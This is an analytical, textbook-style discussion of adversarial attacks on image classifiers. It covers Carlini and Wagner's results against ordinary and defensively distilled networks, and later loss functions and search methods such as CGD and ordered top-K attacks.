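Carlini and Wagner compared their three attacks with the best earlier attacks for each distance on ordinary networks, then tested them on networks hardened by defensive distillation. On the ordinary networks, their $L_0$ and $L_2$ attacks needed much smaller changes than the earlier attacks, while their $L_\infty$ attack was only slightly better than its closest competitor. Distillation stopped none of the three. These networks are small or old by present standards, so the distances are useful for comparing attacks but don't show how robust current classifiers are.

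### Networks, images and targets

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner copied the network design that Papernot and colleagues had used for distillation, with four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The MNIST network classified 99.5% of test images correctly. The CIFAR-10 network classified 80% correctly, when the best networks of the time reached 95%. It had overfitted badly, with 98% accuracy on its training images. For ImageNet, they used a pretrained Inception v3, a network from 2015.

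Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 classified correctly. As in their comparison of objectives, they report average, best and worst cases over target classes. Their "untargeted" ImageNet distance is the smallest among the 100 classes sampled for each image, so a class outside the sample may have been closer.

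An attack counted as successful if it reached the target label at any distance, so a 100% success rate is the least one should expect, and the distances are the informative part of the results. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* makes the same general point that every classifier should fail if the attacker can change the image without limit, so a lower success rate is a sign of a faulty attack.

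Two of the competitors, the fast gradient sign method and its iterative form, limit the perturbation to a fixed size, epsilon. To make them minimum-perturbation attacks, Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest epsilon at which each succeeded.

### Distances on ordinary networks

The table gives mean distances on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for successful attacks only. The success rate is 100% unless a percentage follows the distance. The table includes both versions of JSMA, one using logits and the other probabilities.

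| Distance and attack | MNIST best | MNIST average | MNIST worst | CIFAR-10 best | CIFAR-10 average | CIFAR-10 worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$, Carlini-Wagner | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| $L_0$, JSMA (logits) | 20 | 56 | 180, 98% | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| $L_0$, JSMA (probabilities) | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |
| $L_2$, Carlini-Wagner | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
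| $L_2$, DeepFool | 2.11 | – | – | 0.85 | – | – |
| $L_\infty$, Carlini-Wagner | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| $L_\infty$, fast gradient sign | 0.22 | 0.26, 42% | fails | 0.015, 99% | 0.029, 51% | 0.34, 1% |
| $L_\infty$, iterative gradient sign | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 |

The results on ImageNet were:

| Distance and attack | Untargeted | Average case | Hardest target |
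|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$, Carlini-Wagner | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| $L_2$, Carlini-Wagner | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| $L_2$, DeepFool | 0.91 | – | – |
| $L_\infty$, Carlini-Wagner | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| $L_\infty$, fast gradient sign | 0.004 | 0.064, 2% | fails |
| $L_\infty$, iterative gradient sign | 0.004 | 0.01, 99% | 0.03, 98% |

DeepFool, an untargeted attack that treats the network as linear at each step, was the only $L_2$ attack compared with Carlini-Wagner. Its distance was 5 times as large as the Carlini-Wagner attack's on CIFAR-10 (0.85 against 0.17), 2.8 times on ImageNet (0.91 against 0.32) and 1.6 times on MNIST. For $L_0$, the better version of JSMA changed between 2 and 6 times as many pixels as the Carlini-Wagner attack. Carlini and Wagner summarise the gain for both distances as a factor of 2 to 10. In their tables, the factor is about 1.6 to 6 and reaches 10 only against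 the weaker version of JSMA.

JSMA has no ImageNet result because it searches over pairs of pixels, which would take about $2^{36}$ operations per step on images of that size. Carlini and Wagner count this as a failure on every image, and they add that JSMA succeeds far less often without the search over pairs.

The $L_2$ comparison lacks an obvious baseline, an iterative gradient attack that measures distance in $L_2$. *EAD* (2017), which extends the Carlini-Wagner attack with a penalty on the sum of absolute changes, includes one. It used the same two network designs and gave the iterative attack slightly more gradient computations per image. In the average case, the Carlini-Wagner distance was 18% smaller on MNIST (1.97 against 2.41), 20% smaller on CIFAR-10 (0.39 against 0.49) and 70% smaller on 100 ImageNet images (0.71 against 2.36). Much of the fivefold advantage over DeepFool on CIFAR-10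 therefore arose because DeepFool's perturbations were larger than necessary on that network.

The rerun in *EAD* also confirms the original $L_2$ distances. Its best-case distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.21, compared with Carlini and Wagner's 0.17. The rerun attacked only correctly classified images, while the original set included the roughly 20% that the network already got wrong, which need no change. Dividing 0.17 by 0.8 to exclude those images gives 0.21.

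In the earlier comparison of objectives, $f_6$ with the change of variables had an average-case distance of 3.47 on MNIST, about twice the 1.76 reported here for what should be nearly the same attack. Carlini and Wagner do not explain the difference. The rerun is much closer to the lower figure, so it is best to use the distances from the comparison of objectives only to compare the objectives with one another.

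### The small gain in $L_\infty$

In $L_\infty$, iterative gradient sign found perturbations nearly as small as the Carlini-Wagner attack's. Its distances were 8% to 19% larger on MNIST, but in the best case on CIFAR-10 its distance was smaller, at 0.0078 against 0.0092, so the abstract's claim that the new attacks are "never worse" is wrong for that case. The Carlini-Wagner attack had a clearer advantage for difficult targets on ImageNet, where it never failed and needed a distance of 0.01 for the hardest target, against 0.03 for iterative gradient sign.

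The three-way tie at 0.004 on untargeted ImageNet attacks does not show which attack is strongest. Pixels have 256 possible values, so the smallest change to a valid image is 1/255, or 0.0039, and all three attacks reached that minimum.

Carlini and Wagner also write that they can give an ImageNet image any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes a pixel by one grey level. But their average distance for a random target was 0.006, about one and a half levels, so the claim holds for untargeted attacks and some targets but not for every label.

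### How visible the changes were

Distances on different datasets are hard to compare because the images differ in size. If the average-case $L_2$ change for each dataset were spread evenly over all the values in an image, each value would change by about 16 grey levels on MNIST, 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and half a level on ImageNet. MNIST was the hardest of the three to attack, though it is the easiest to classify. Carlini and Wagner found nearly all of their $L_2$ examples indistinguishable from the originals. One of the few exceptions was a 7 altered to be classified as a 6. The $L_0$ changes on MNIST were noticeable.

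Carlini and Wagner also attacked an entirely black image, looking for the smallest change that would make the network classify it as each digit. In an earlier version of this test using JSMA, a person could recognise the resulting digits for several of the classes. None of the digits produced by the new attacks was recognisable, so the network classified images as digits even though they looked nothing like digits. The network already classified the black image as a 1, so that class needed no change.

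### Cost

Finding smaller perturbations took more computation. Carlini and Wagner estimate that their $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, and about 10 times slower than iterative gradient sign. Their $L_0$ attack is 2 to 10 times slower than a version of JSMA that they had already made 50 times faster.

These factors are rough because only the $L_2$ program attacks hundreds of images at once on a graphics processor, which makes it 10 to 100 times faster. Carlini and Wagner declined to publish exact times because they thought an unfair comparison would be worse than none. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, which is a short time for an attacker but a long time for a defender who wants to generate adversarial examples throughout training.

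In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) judges the attack too slow and too complicated. He recalls that Adam, the 10,000 iterations, the search over *c* and the tanh change of variables each improved the result by about 5%, and that plain gradient descent without them would still have been a passable attack. He considers PGD better because it is simpler.

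### The break of defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner then distilled the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at *T* = 100, the temperature that had looked safest. All the earlier attacks failed on the distilled networks, mostly because their gradients had rounded to zero. The new attacks succeeded on every image under all three distance metrics. The table compares the average-case distances before and after distillation.

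| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| $L_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

The $L_0$ row bears most directly on the original claim. Papernot and colleagues had reported that distillation raised the average share of input values an attacker must change on MNIST from 1.55% to 14.08%, a ninefold increase. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, distillation raised the number from 16 pixels to 19, or from 2.0% of the image to 2.4%.

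Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "added almost no value", with slightly larger $L_0$ and $L_2$ distances and about the same $L_\infty$ distances. That is fair for MNIST and for $L_0$, but on CIFAR-10 the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances nearly doubled. The increase is still far too small to make the network secure, since an $L_2$ distance of 0.60 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by less than three grey levels. The true gain may also be smaller than measured, because the distances for both networks are upper bounds on the minimum, and the bound may be looser for the distilled network.

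The best-case $L_\infty$ distance printed for the distilled CIFAR-10 network, 0.002, must be a misprint. Any successful change to a valid image has an $L_\infty$ distance of at least 0.0039, so the mean would be at least about 0.003 even if a fifth of the images needed no change.

Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at distillation temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked each one with JSMA and with their $L_2$ attack. JSMA's success rate fell steeply as the temperature rose, as it had in the original tests, which had suggested that temperature controlled the strength of the defence. The mean distance found by the stronger $L_2$ attack had no relation to temperature, with a correlation of −0.05, so raising the temperature did not make the networks more robust to it.

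They ran this test only on MNIST, and the result does not carry over to CIFAR-10. In the *EAD* rerun, the average-case $L_2$ distance on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.36 at *T* = 1 to 0.53 at *T* = 20 and 0.61 at *T* = 100. The correlation between temperature and distance is about 0.85 over the eleven temperatures tested. In the average case, the attack still succeeded on every image at every temperature.

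### Transfer with a high kappa

An attacker who cannot get useful gradients from a defended network can create adversarial images using an undefended network and try them on the defended one. Carlini and Wagner argue that any real defence has to stop such images from working.

Examples made with kappa = 0 rarely transfer, because another network's boundary between the classes lies in a slightly different place. To measure the effect of a larger kappa, Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, and tested adversarial examples made on one against the other. The share that transferred rose linearly as kappa went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When they replaced the second network with a distilled one, transfer still reached 100%, but only at kappa = 40.

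Transferring adversarial examples from an ordinary network also breaks distillation, without using the distilled network's gradients. The distilled network's inflated logits do not matter either, because kappa sets the margin in the ordinary network's logits.

The *EAD* rerun, which also transferred examples from an ordinary MNIST network to one distilled at *T* = 100, gives a less complete picture of success. The table lists the share of examples that the distilled network assigned to the intended target, and the mean $L_2$ distance of those that transferred in the average case.

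| Kappa | Easiest target | Random target | $L_2$, random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4% | 1.1% | 1.03 | 0% |
| 10 | 42.2% | 6.5% | 2.00 | 0% |
| 20 | 92.9% | 44.4% | 3.32 | 2.4% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 78.1% | 4.15 | 23% |
| 40 | 100% | 87.4% | 4.98 | 21% |
| 50 | 100% | 80.6% | 5.64 | 0.5% |
| 60 | 100% | 67.9% | 6.40 | 0% |

For random targets, transfer peaked at 87.4% and then declined. *EAD* attributes the decline to the optimiser, which may fail to find any image with such a large lead. The rerun used 1,000 iterations for each value of *c*, a tenth of the original number, which may explain part of the gap between 87.4% and the original 100%. The original figure may also count any wrong label as a success.

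Transfer at high kappa requires larger perturbations. At kappa = 40, the random-target examples were 4.98 away from the original images, about two and a half times the minimum distance of 1.97 on the ordinary network. A successful transfer proves that a defence has left adversarial examples in place, but the transferred image's distance from the original is a poor estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

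### Two tests for new defences

Carlini and Wagner ended by asking designers of defences to run a strong attack directly on the defended network and also to test it with high-confidence examples transferred from an undefended one. For the direct attack they recommended $L_2$, arguing that a defence that stops their $L_2$ attack will also stop their $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ attacks.

Robustness in $L_2$ gives only a weak guarantee in $L_\infty$. Changing each of *n* pixels by $\epsilon$ gives an $L_2$ distance of $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, so if an MNIST network has no adversarial example within an $L_2$ distance of 2, this guarantees only that it has none within an $L_\infty$ distance of 2/28, or about 0.07. The adversarial examples found for the undefended network were already at an average $L_\infty$ distance of 0.16. An evaluator should attack in whichever distance the defence is meant to resist.

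The paper's lasting effect was on how researchers test defences. By 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* described evaluation with iterative optimisation attacks, including this one, as standard practice. Many new defences then passed such tests by making gradients useless to attackers, as did seven of the nine examined in that study. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to tailor attacks to them. No single attack strategy was enough for all thirteen.

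## What the objective misses in the other logits

The logit margin depends on only two logits at a time, the target's and the leading rival's. A step that lowers the leading rival may lift another class above it, and the gradient changes only on the next step, when that class has become the leading rival. This is one of three faults that go by the name "greedy", and each has a different remedy:

- Gradient descent moves only downhill, so it can settle in a local minimum. Carlini and Wagner call this a greedy search and restart it from random points.
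- When *c* is too large, the early steps lower the margin as fast as possible with almost no regard for distance. A search for the smallest working *c* limits this.
- The margin's gradient has no term for any class except the target and the leading rival. Random starts and a better *c* do not change that.

### Two rivals that alternate

Suppose that an attacker may change two pixels, by *u* and *v*, and that two classes, *a* and *b*, lead the target by

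$$g_a = 1 - u + 2v, \qquad g_b = 1 + 2u - v$$

Both leads are 1 on the original image, and the attack succeeds once neither is above zero. A small change can remove either lead alone. A change of (0.2, −0.4), at a distance of 0.45, brings *a*'s lead down to zero, but it raises *b*'s to 1.8. The smallest change that brings both leads to zero is (−1, −1), at a distance of 1.41.

With a step size of 1, PGD's sign steps lead to these positions when they follow the larger lead and when they follow the sum of the two:

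| Step | Larger lead: position | $g_a$, $g_b$ | Sum of leads: position | $g_a$, $g_b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 1, 1 |
| 1 | (1, −1) | −2, 4 | (−1, −1) | 0, 0 |
| 2 | (0, 0) | 1, 1 | (−2, −2) | −1, −1 |

When the attack minimizes only the larger lead, its first step takes the target class past *a* but far behind *b*. Its second step returns to the start, and the cycle repeats forever. If the program breaks the initial tie in favour of *b*, the attack makes the same two moves in the opposite order. If the attack instead minimizes the sum of the leads, 2 + *u* + *v*, it decreases both pixels, since that makes the sum fall fastest. One step then reaches the border and a second crosses it.

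A smaller step size does not break the cycle. Every sign step on the larger lead moves one pixel up and the other down by the same amount, so *u* + *v* stays at zero. The two leads therefore always add up to 2, and the larger one is at least 1. Momentum does not help either, because it only adds multiples of earlier steps, which lie on the same line. A random start moves the search to a parallel line, where the attack can succeed only if *u* + *v* is already −2 or less. All of this holds until a pixel reaches the edge of the allowed region, where clipping can change *u* + *v*.

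The cycle in this example comes entirely from following one rival logit at a time. The objective is the larger of two linear functions, which is convex, so it has no local minimum other than a global one. It also has no distance term, so *c* has no effect.

Real images have thousands of pixels, and at many of them the same change lowers the leads over both rivals. Sign steps make progress at those pixels even while the rivals alternate. A fixed budget limits how far each pixel can move, so cycling probably matters most late in an attack, when the pixels that help against both rivals have reached their limits.

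### Full gradients and Adam

A search that uses the full gradient makes slow progress in this example. With a step size of *h*, a step against *a*'s gradient moves the pixels by (*h*, −2*h*), which lowers *a*'s lead by 5*h* and raises *b*'s by 4*h*. The next step, against *b*'s gradient, lowers *b*'s lead by 5*h* and raises *a*'s by 4*h*. Together, the two steps move the pixels by (−*h*, −*h*) and lower both leads by *h*. At *h* = 0.1, the search takes 20 steps to reach the border, and its zigzag path is 4.47 long although the border is 1.41 away. Stepping against the gradient of the sum of the two leads takes 10 steps in a straight line.

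Adam smooths the zigzag because it divides a running average of each pixel's gradient by the gradient's typical size. Here each pixel's gradient alternates between −1 and 2, so its average is 0.5 and its root mean square is 1.58. On average, Adam moves both pixels in the right direction at about a third of its normal speed. With a learning rate of 0.01 applied directly to the pixels, Adam takes roughly 320 steps to reach the border, or about 100 with the summed leads.

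A delay of 220 steps matters little in a run of 10,000 iterations, but it is longer than an entire run of 30. Alternation between rival classes should therefore slow the standard $L_2$ attack somewhat but rarely stop it from finding an adversarial example, while an attack that takes only a few dozen steps may fail to find one.

Both objectives have the same closest adversarial example, (−1, −1). With squared distance, minimising over *u* and *v* gives this point when *c* is at least 4 for the margin and at least 2 for the summed leads. Passing *a* alone would need a *c* of only 0.4. Rivals that pull in opposite directions therefore raise the required constant as well as the distance, and a search that starts from a low *c* has to raise it further.

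### Switching on real networks

Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, looked for this behaviour in targeted $L_\infty$ attacks on adversarially trained networks. They ran Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and adds momentum, for 100 iterations with three losses. The logit margin worked best against six of the seven CIFAR-10 networks and the ImageNet network. But many of its failures followed the pattern of the example above. In one attack on a CIFAR-10 image with class 7 as the target, the prediction alternated between classes 8 and 9 over the last 40 iterations, and the target's logit never exceeded both of theirs at once.

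To measure how common this is, Lin and colleagues attacked 512 CIFAR-10 images at 320 values of epsilon, from 0.1/255 to 32/255. For each run, they counted how many times the prediction changed to the same class before the attack succeeded or ran out of iterations. On a network trained to keep its inputs far from the class boundaries, the prediction changed to the same class at least ten times for at least one epsilon on 226 images. On a network trained with a fast form of adversarial training, this happened on 265 images.

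The shares, 44% and 52%, are large, but an image counts if just one of its 320 runs meets the criterion, so the share at any single epsilon must be smaller. The count also includes runs that switched repeatedly and then succeeded. It shows that rival classes often alternate, but measuring how this affects success requires comparing losses.

### Summing over every class above the target

The loss that Lin and colleagues propose, the minimal difference loss, replaces the largest gap with a sum over all the gaps that are still positive:

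$$\sum_i \left(Z(x')_i + \delta - Z(x')_t\right)^+$$

A class contributes only while its logit is at least as high as the target's, and all contributing classes have the same weight. The target's own term is constant, so it has no gradient. The constant $\delta = 10^{-15}$ is meant to keep the gradient nonzero when another class exactly ties with the target, as at (−1, −1) in the example. This works only in 64-bit arithmetic, because in 32-bit arithmetic adding $10^{-15}$ to a logit of ordinary size doesn't change it. Exact ties are rare enough that this should seldom matter.

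The summed margin reduced switching. The largest number of changes to one class was lower than with the ordinary margin at every epsilon from 0.8/255 to 16.3/255 on the first of the two networks, and from 0.7/255 to 27.3/255 on the other. After correction for 320 tests, the difference was statistically significant at 203 values of epsilon on the network trained for distance from the boundaries and at 309 on the one trained with the fast method.

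The gain in adversarial examples was modest. Lin and colleagues attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with one random target each, repeated every attack from 20 random starts, and recorded how many examples each method found that another missed. Subtracting these counts shows how much was gained by using the new loss in an otherwise unchanged Auto-PGD, and how much more by Constrained Gradient Descent (CGD), their new search method, which uses the same loss. All seven networks had been trained to resist perturbations with an epsilon of 8/255, and the table labels them by how their training differed.

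| Network | New loss, epsilon 8/255 | New search, epsilon 8/255 | New loss, epsilon 16/255 | New search, epsilon 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from boundaries | +109 | +59 | +277 | +34 |
| Fast adversarial training | +30 | +22 | +88 | +49 |
| Pre-training | +35 | +5 | +80 | +16 |
| Focus on misclassified examples | +27 | +1 | +75 | +63 |
| Pruning | +29 | +5 | +28 | +28 |
| Unlabelled data | +28 | +4 | +27 | +34 |
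| Weight perturbation | +27 | +8 | +27 | +47 |

Each entry is the mean number of additional adversarial examples per 10,000 attempts. At 16/255, the summed margin found between 0.6% and 4.5% more examples than the ordinary margin, and the loss accounts for about two thirds of the combined improvement. At 8/255, the budget for which the networks were trained, the summed margin added about 30 examples on six of the networks, or 0.3 percentage points of targeted success, so an evaluator using only the ordinary margin would have measured nearly the same success rate on those six.

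The network trained for distance from the boundaries is the exception. At 16/255, cross-entropy found 167 more examples there than the margin did, and the summed margin found 110 more than cross-entropy. This fits the switching explanation, because targeted cross-entropy also has a term for every rival. In the example with *a* and *b*, the two rivals start with equal probabilities, so cross-entropy weights them equally and takes the same first step as the sum. On the other six networks, cross-entropy was weaker than the margin at both budgets.

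On ImageNet, the percentages look much larger. Lin and colleagues report that CGD found 11.0% more examples than Auto-PGD with the margin at an epsilon of 4/255, and 13.6% more at 8/255. These are about 14 and 43 additional examples in 50,000 attempts, of which the loss contributed 11 and 38. The margin must then have succeeded on only about 130 and 320 attempts, less than 1%. With a budget that small, an attack on a hardened network almost never reaches a random target among a thousand classes, so a few dozen images make a large relative difference.

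The summed margin also misses some examples that the ordinary margin finds. On the network trained for distance from the boundaries, at 16/255, it found 363 examples that the ordinary margin missed, but missed 86 that the ordinary margin found. An evaluator with enough computing time can find more examples by running both than by running either alone.

All of these tests used a fixed budget, and the summed margin is less suited to a search for the smallest perturbation. If *m* classes are above the target, its gradient is

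$$\sum_{i:\, Z_i > Z_t} \nabla Z_i - m\,\nabla Z_t$$

For a random target on ImageNet, *m* is likely to be in the hundreds at the start and falls to 1 or 2 near the border. The gradient therefore shrinks greatly along the path, whereas it grows for the objectives built on probabilities. A constant *c* that suits the border makes the early steps far too strong, the same problem that an oversized *c* causes. Dividing the sum by *m* would remove most of this change, but Lin and colleagues did not test that version.

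### Constrained Gradient Descent

The loss in PGD contains nothing about the clipping that follows each step. The gradient may therefore keep pushing against a limit while a successful perturbation lies in another direction. CGD drops the clipping during the search and puts the limit into the loss. For each pixel value, the overrun $o_i$ is the amount by which it lies outside its permitted range, and the quantity to minimise is

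$$w \cdot L_{\text{cls}} + (1 - w) \sum_i o_i^2$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the summed margin. The weight *w* plays the part of *c*, with a difference in purpose: CGD penalises only changes beyond epsilon, while the Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack penalises all change. In this respect CGD resembles their $L_\infty$ attack, which penalises every pixel change above a threshold because a penalty on the largest change alone made pixels alternate, much as the margin can make classes alternate.

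A CGD run goes through these steps:

1. Start from a random perturbation and take one sign step of size epsilon.
2. Continue with Adam on the combined loss, with *w* starting at 0.1, and let pixels leave the allowed region.
3. Whenever any pixel exceeds its limit by more than a threshold, halve *w*, which strengthens the pull back towards the region.
4. Halve the threshold at fixed checkpoints, so that the image has to move closer to the limits as the run goes on.
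5. After every step, round and clip a copy of the image, and stop if the network assigns the copy to the target class.

CGD found more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD with the summed margin in 139 of 140 comparisons on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. In a stricter per-image test, the advantage was significant in 11 of 16 combinations of network and epsilon after correction for multiple testing. CGD also took 11% to 19% less time.

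Lin and colleagues chose CGD's starting threshold for each network by grid search but ran Auto-PGD with its default settings, so some of CGD's advantage may come from tuning. They also changed the optimiser and the treatment of the limits together, and never ran CGD with the ordinary margin in the targeted tests. The results therefore don't show how much the summed loss adds once Adam is smoothing the alternation. For an untargeted version of CGD, they returned to a margin with one rival, since an untargeted attack has to lift only one wrong class above the correct one.

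### The loss on the whole output distribution

Another way to include the other classes is to specify a target for the entire output. *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (Zhang and Wu, 2019) first examines where the correct class ranks after a successful attack. Zhang and Wu attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on an undefended ResNet-50 with the Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack, using nine values of *c*. With 1,000 iterations for each *c*, every attack reached its target, but the correct class ranked 2.6 on average and was among the top five predictions for 87% of the images. With 30 iterations for each *c*, its average rank was 20.4.

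A minimum-perturbation attack with kappa = 0 is expected to leave the correct class ranked close to 2, because the search stops where the target just overtakes its leading rival, which is usually the correct class. Zhang and Wu present this low rank as a weakness, but it is a sign that the search has stayed near the border. Untargeted PGD pushed the correct class down to rank 306 on average, but its mean $L_2$ distance was 14.2, compared with 0.516 for the long Carlini-Wagner run. The rank matters if a later part of a system uses the top five predictions, since the attack would leave the correct class among them.

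Their second finding bears more directly on the objective. They replaced the margin with a loss that compares the network's probabilities *F* with a chosen distribution *P*:

$$\text{KL}(F \,\|\, P) = \sum_i F_i \log \frac{F_i}{P_i}$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. To construct *P*, Zhang and Wu give the target a logit of 10 and every other class a logit between −1 and 1, with higher logits for classes whose names are closer in meaning to the target's. They then apply the softmax, which gives the target a probability of at least 89%. The rest of the attack, including the distance term and the search over *c*, follows Carlini and Wagner.

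The mean distances for random targets were smaller than with the margin, and all the attacks succeeded on at least 99.9% of images:

| Network | Search | Logit margin | Loss on the distribution | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9 × 30 iterations | 1.273 | 0.696 | 45% |
| ResNet-50 | 9 × 1,000 iterations | 0.516 | 0.472 | 9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 9 × 30 iterations | 1.008 | 0.678 | 33% |
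| DenseNet-121 | 9 × 1,000 iterations | 0.528 | 0.485 | 8% |

The advantage shrinks as the search gets longer, as the two-rival example predicts for Adam. But Zhang and Wu did not count switches, and other causes could produce the same pattern. They also did not test plain targeted cross-entropy, which also has a term for every class. Ozbulak and colleagues found it faster than the margin on ResNet-50. So the gain may come from using the softmax and may not require a carefully designed *P*.

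A later experiment from the same group gives reason for caution about the 45%. Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023), in *QuadAttacK*, ran both losses on ResNet-50 for 30 iterations with a single constant. The mean distance was 1.53 with the margin and 1.48 with the loss on the distribution, a difference of 3%. Their implementation also reset the optimiser after about five steps, which improved every method they tested. The first steps of a run enlarge the perturbation quickly, and without a reset the optimiser's momentum keeps it large even when the gradient points back towards the original image. Some of the margin's deficit in the 2019 short runs may therefore have come from momentum, though the two experiments also differ in the search over *c*.

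The loss has a weakness of its own if one takes the printed formula literally. Differentiating it gives the logit of class *i* the weight

$$F_i \left(\log \frac{F_i}{P_i} - \text{KL}(F \,\|\, P)\right)$$

so every weight contains the class's own probability. At logits of 10, 4 and 1 with the second class as the target, that probability is 0.25%, and the target's weight is about 25 times smaller than under the margin. On a defensively distilled network it rounds to zero. The correct class then has a probability of exactly 1 and a weight of zero too, so the attack has no gradient to follow. With *F* and *P* exchanged, the weights would be $F_i - P_i$, which stay large at the start of an attack. Zhang and Wu tested only undefended networks, where the difference need not show. Anyone who uses this loss to judge a defence should check which order the program computes.

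### Several targets in a fixed order

The other logits matter far more when the attacker wants to control more than the top prediction. An ordered top-*K* attack must make *K* chosen classes the top *K* predictions in a chosen order. Paniagua and colleagues give the example of a tool that sorts mammograms into seven levels of cancer risk. An attacker who wants to delay a patient's treatment could aim for "moderate", "low" and "minimal" as the top three, because a plausible ranking is harder to detect than a jumbled one.

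On ImageNet, the condition for success is a chain of 999 inequalities between logits, whatever the value of *K*. Each target must exceed the next one in the list, and the last must exceed all the remaining classes. Zhang and Wu extended the margin to this problem by adding up one hinge for each target:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left(R_i - Z(x')_{t_i}\right)^+$$

Here $t_i$ is the target meant for place *i*, and $R_i$ is the highest logit among all classes except the first *i* targets. With *K* = 1 this is the ordinary objective. Each of the *K* terms still compares its target with only one other logit. For five random targets on ResNet-50, the extended margin succeeded on 29% of attempts in the short search, while the loss on the distribution succeeded on 81%. Both always succeeded in the long search, but the mean $L_2$ distance was 2.16 with the margin and 1.35 with the distribution. That is a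 reduction of 37%, compared with 9% for the top-1 attack. Unlike in the top-1 case, a thousand iterations for each *c* did not close the gap.

Paniagua and colleagues describe a failure case with five classes. The targets are 2, 3 and 1, in that order, and the network currently ranks the classes 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The targets are already in the right order and only need to move above the others. In their version of the extended loss, the sum pulls class 4 down and the targets up, but no term preserves the targets' order. A single step can produce the ranking 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, which has the right three classes on top in the wrong order.

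The last layer of a classifier is linear, so all the inequalities are linear in the features that enter it. At every iteration, their attack solves a quadratic programme, which minimises a squared distance under linear constraints, to find the nearest feature vector that satisfies every inequality. The distance from the current features to that vector then replaces a hand-made loss in the gradient step on the pixels.

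The table below compares the three methods on DenseNet-121 with random targets. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean $L_2$ distance of the successful examples, and the searches differ between rows.

| Targets | Search | Extended margin | Loss on the distribution | Quadratic programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 30 | 99.9%, 1.41 | 99.9%, 1.36 | 99.9%, 1.26 |
| 5 | 9 × 30 | 85.7%, 2.99 | 96.9%, 1.56 | 99.3%, 1.49 |
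| 10 | 1 × 60 | 13.9%, 6.75 | 51.1%, 4.76 | 99.6%, 4.63 |

The choice of method hardly matters for one target. On a vision transformer, a network built on attention instead of convolutions, the ordinary margin had a slightly smaller mean distance than the quadratic programme, 1.45 against 1.52. With ten targets on DenseNet-121 and a limit of 60 iterations, the extended margin almost always failed, while the quadratic programme almost always succeeded. An objective that follows only one rival for each target does worse as more inequalities have to hold at the same time.

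The newest of these attacks comes from Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*. They decide against shortening the list of inequalities by requiring the last target to exceed the maximum of all the non-target logits, as Carlini and Wagner do, because the maximum makes the gradient switch from class to class during the search. Their attack keeps individual constraints for the targets and for a limited number of other classes, such as five times as many as there are targets, and adds one differentiable term. With 20 targets, this reduces the 999 constraints to roughly a hundred. The attack then treats the network as linear around the current image and solves for the pixels directly, without going through the features. In tests with 1 to 30 targets on four ImageNet networks, it consistently did better than the 2023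 method on a score that combines success rate with perturbation size.

### Why counting every logit fails

If one rival is too few, an attacker might count all the logits. JSMA did this before the Carlini-Wagner attack existed, and its failure is the best argument for a narrow objective. In the version that uses logits, JSMA considers pairs of pixels *p* and *q* and computes two sums of slopes:

$$\alpha_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{j \ne t} \frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

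Here $\alpha_{pq}$ is the effect of the pair on the target's logit and $\beta_{pq}$ is its total effect on the logits of all the other classes. JSMA considers only pairs with $\alpha_{pq} > 0$ and $\beta_{pq} < 0$. It picks the one with the largest $-\alpha_{pq}\beta_{pq}$, changes those pixels and repeats.

The trouble lies in $\beta_{pq}$, which gives a class with no chance of winning the same weight as the leading rival. Suppose the logits are 10 for "cat", 4 for the target "dog", 1 for "truck" and −100 for "ship". To keep the arithmetic short, compare single pixels instead of pairs. The columns give the change in each logit per unit of change in the pixel:

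| Pixel | Cat | Dog (target) | Truck | Ship | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −3 | +5 | 0 | +7 | 5 | +4 | 8 |
| Second | −0.5 | +1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −3.5 | 1.5 |

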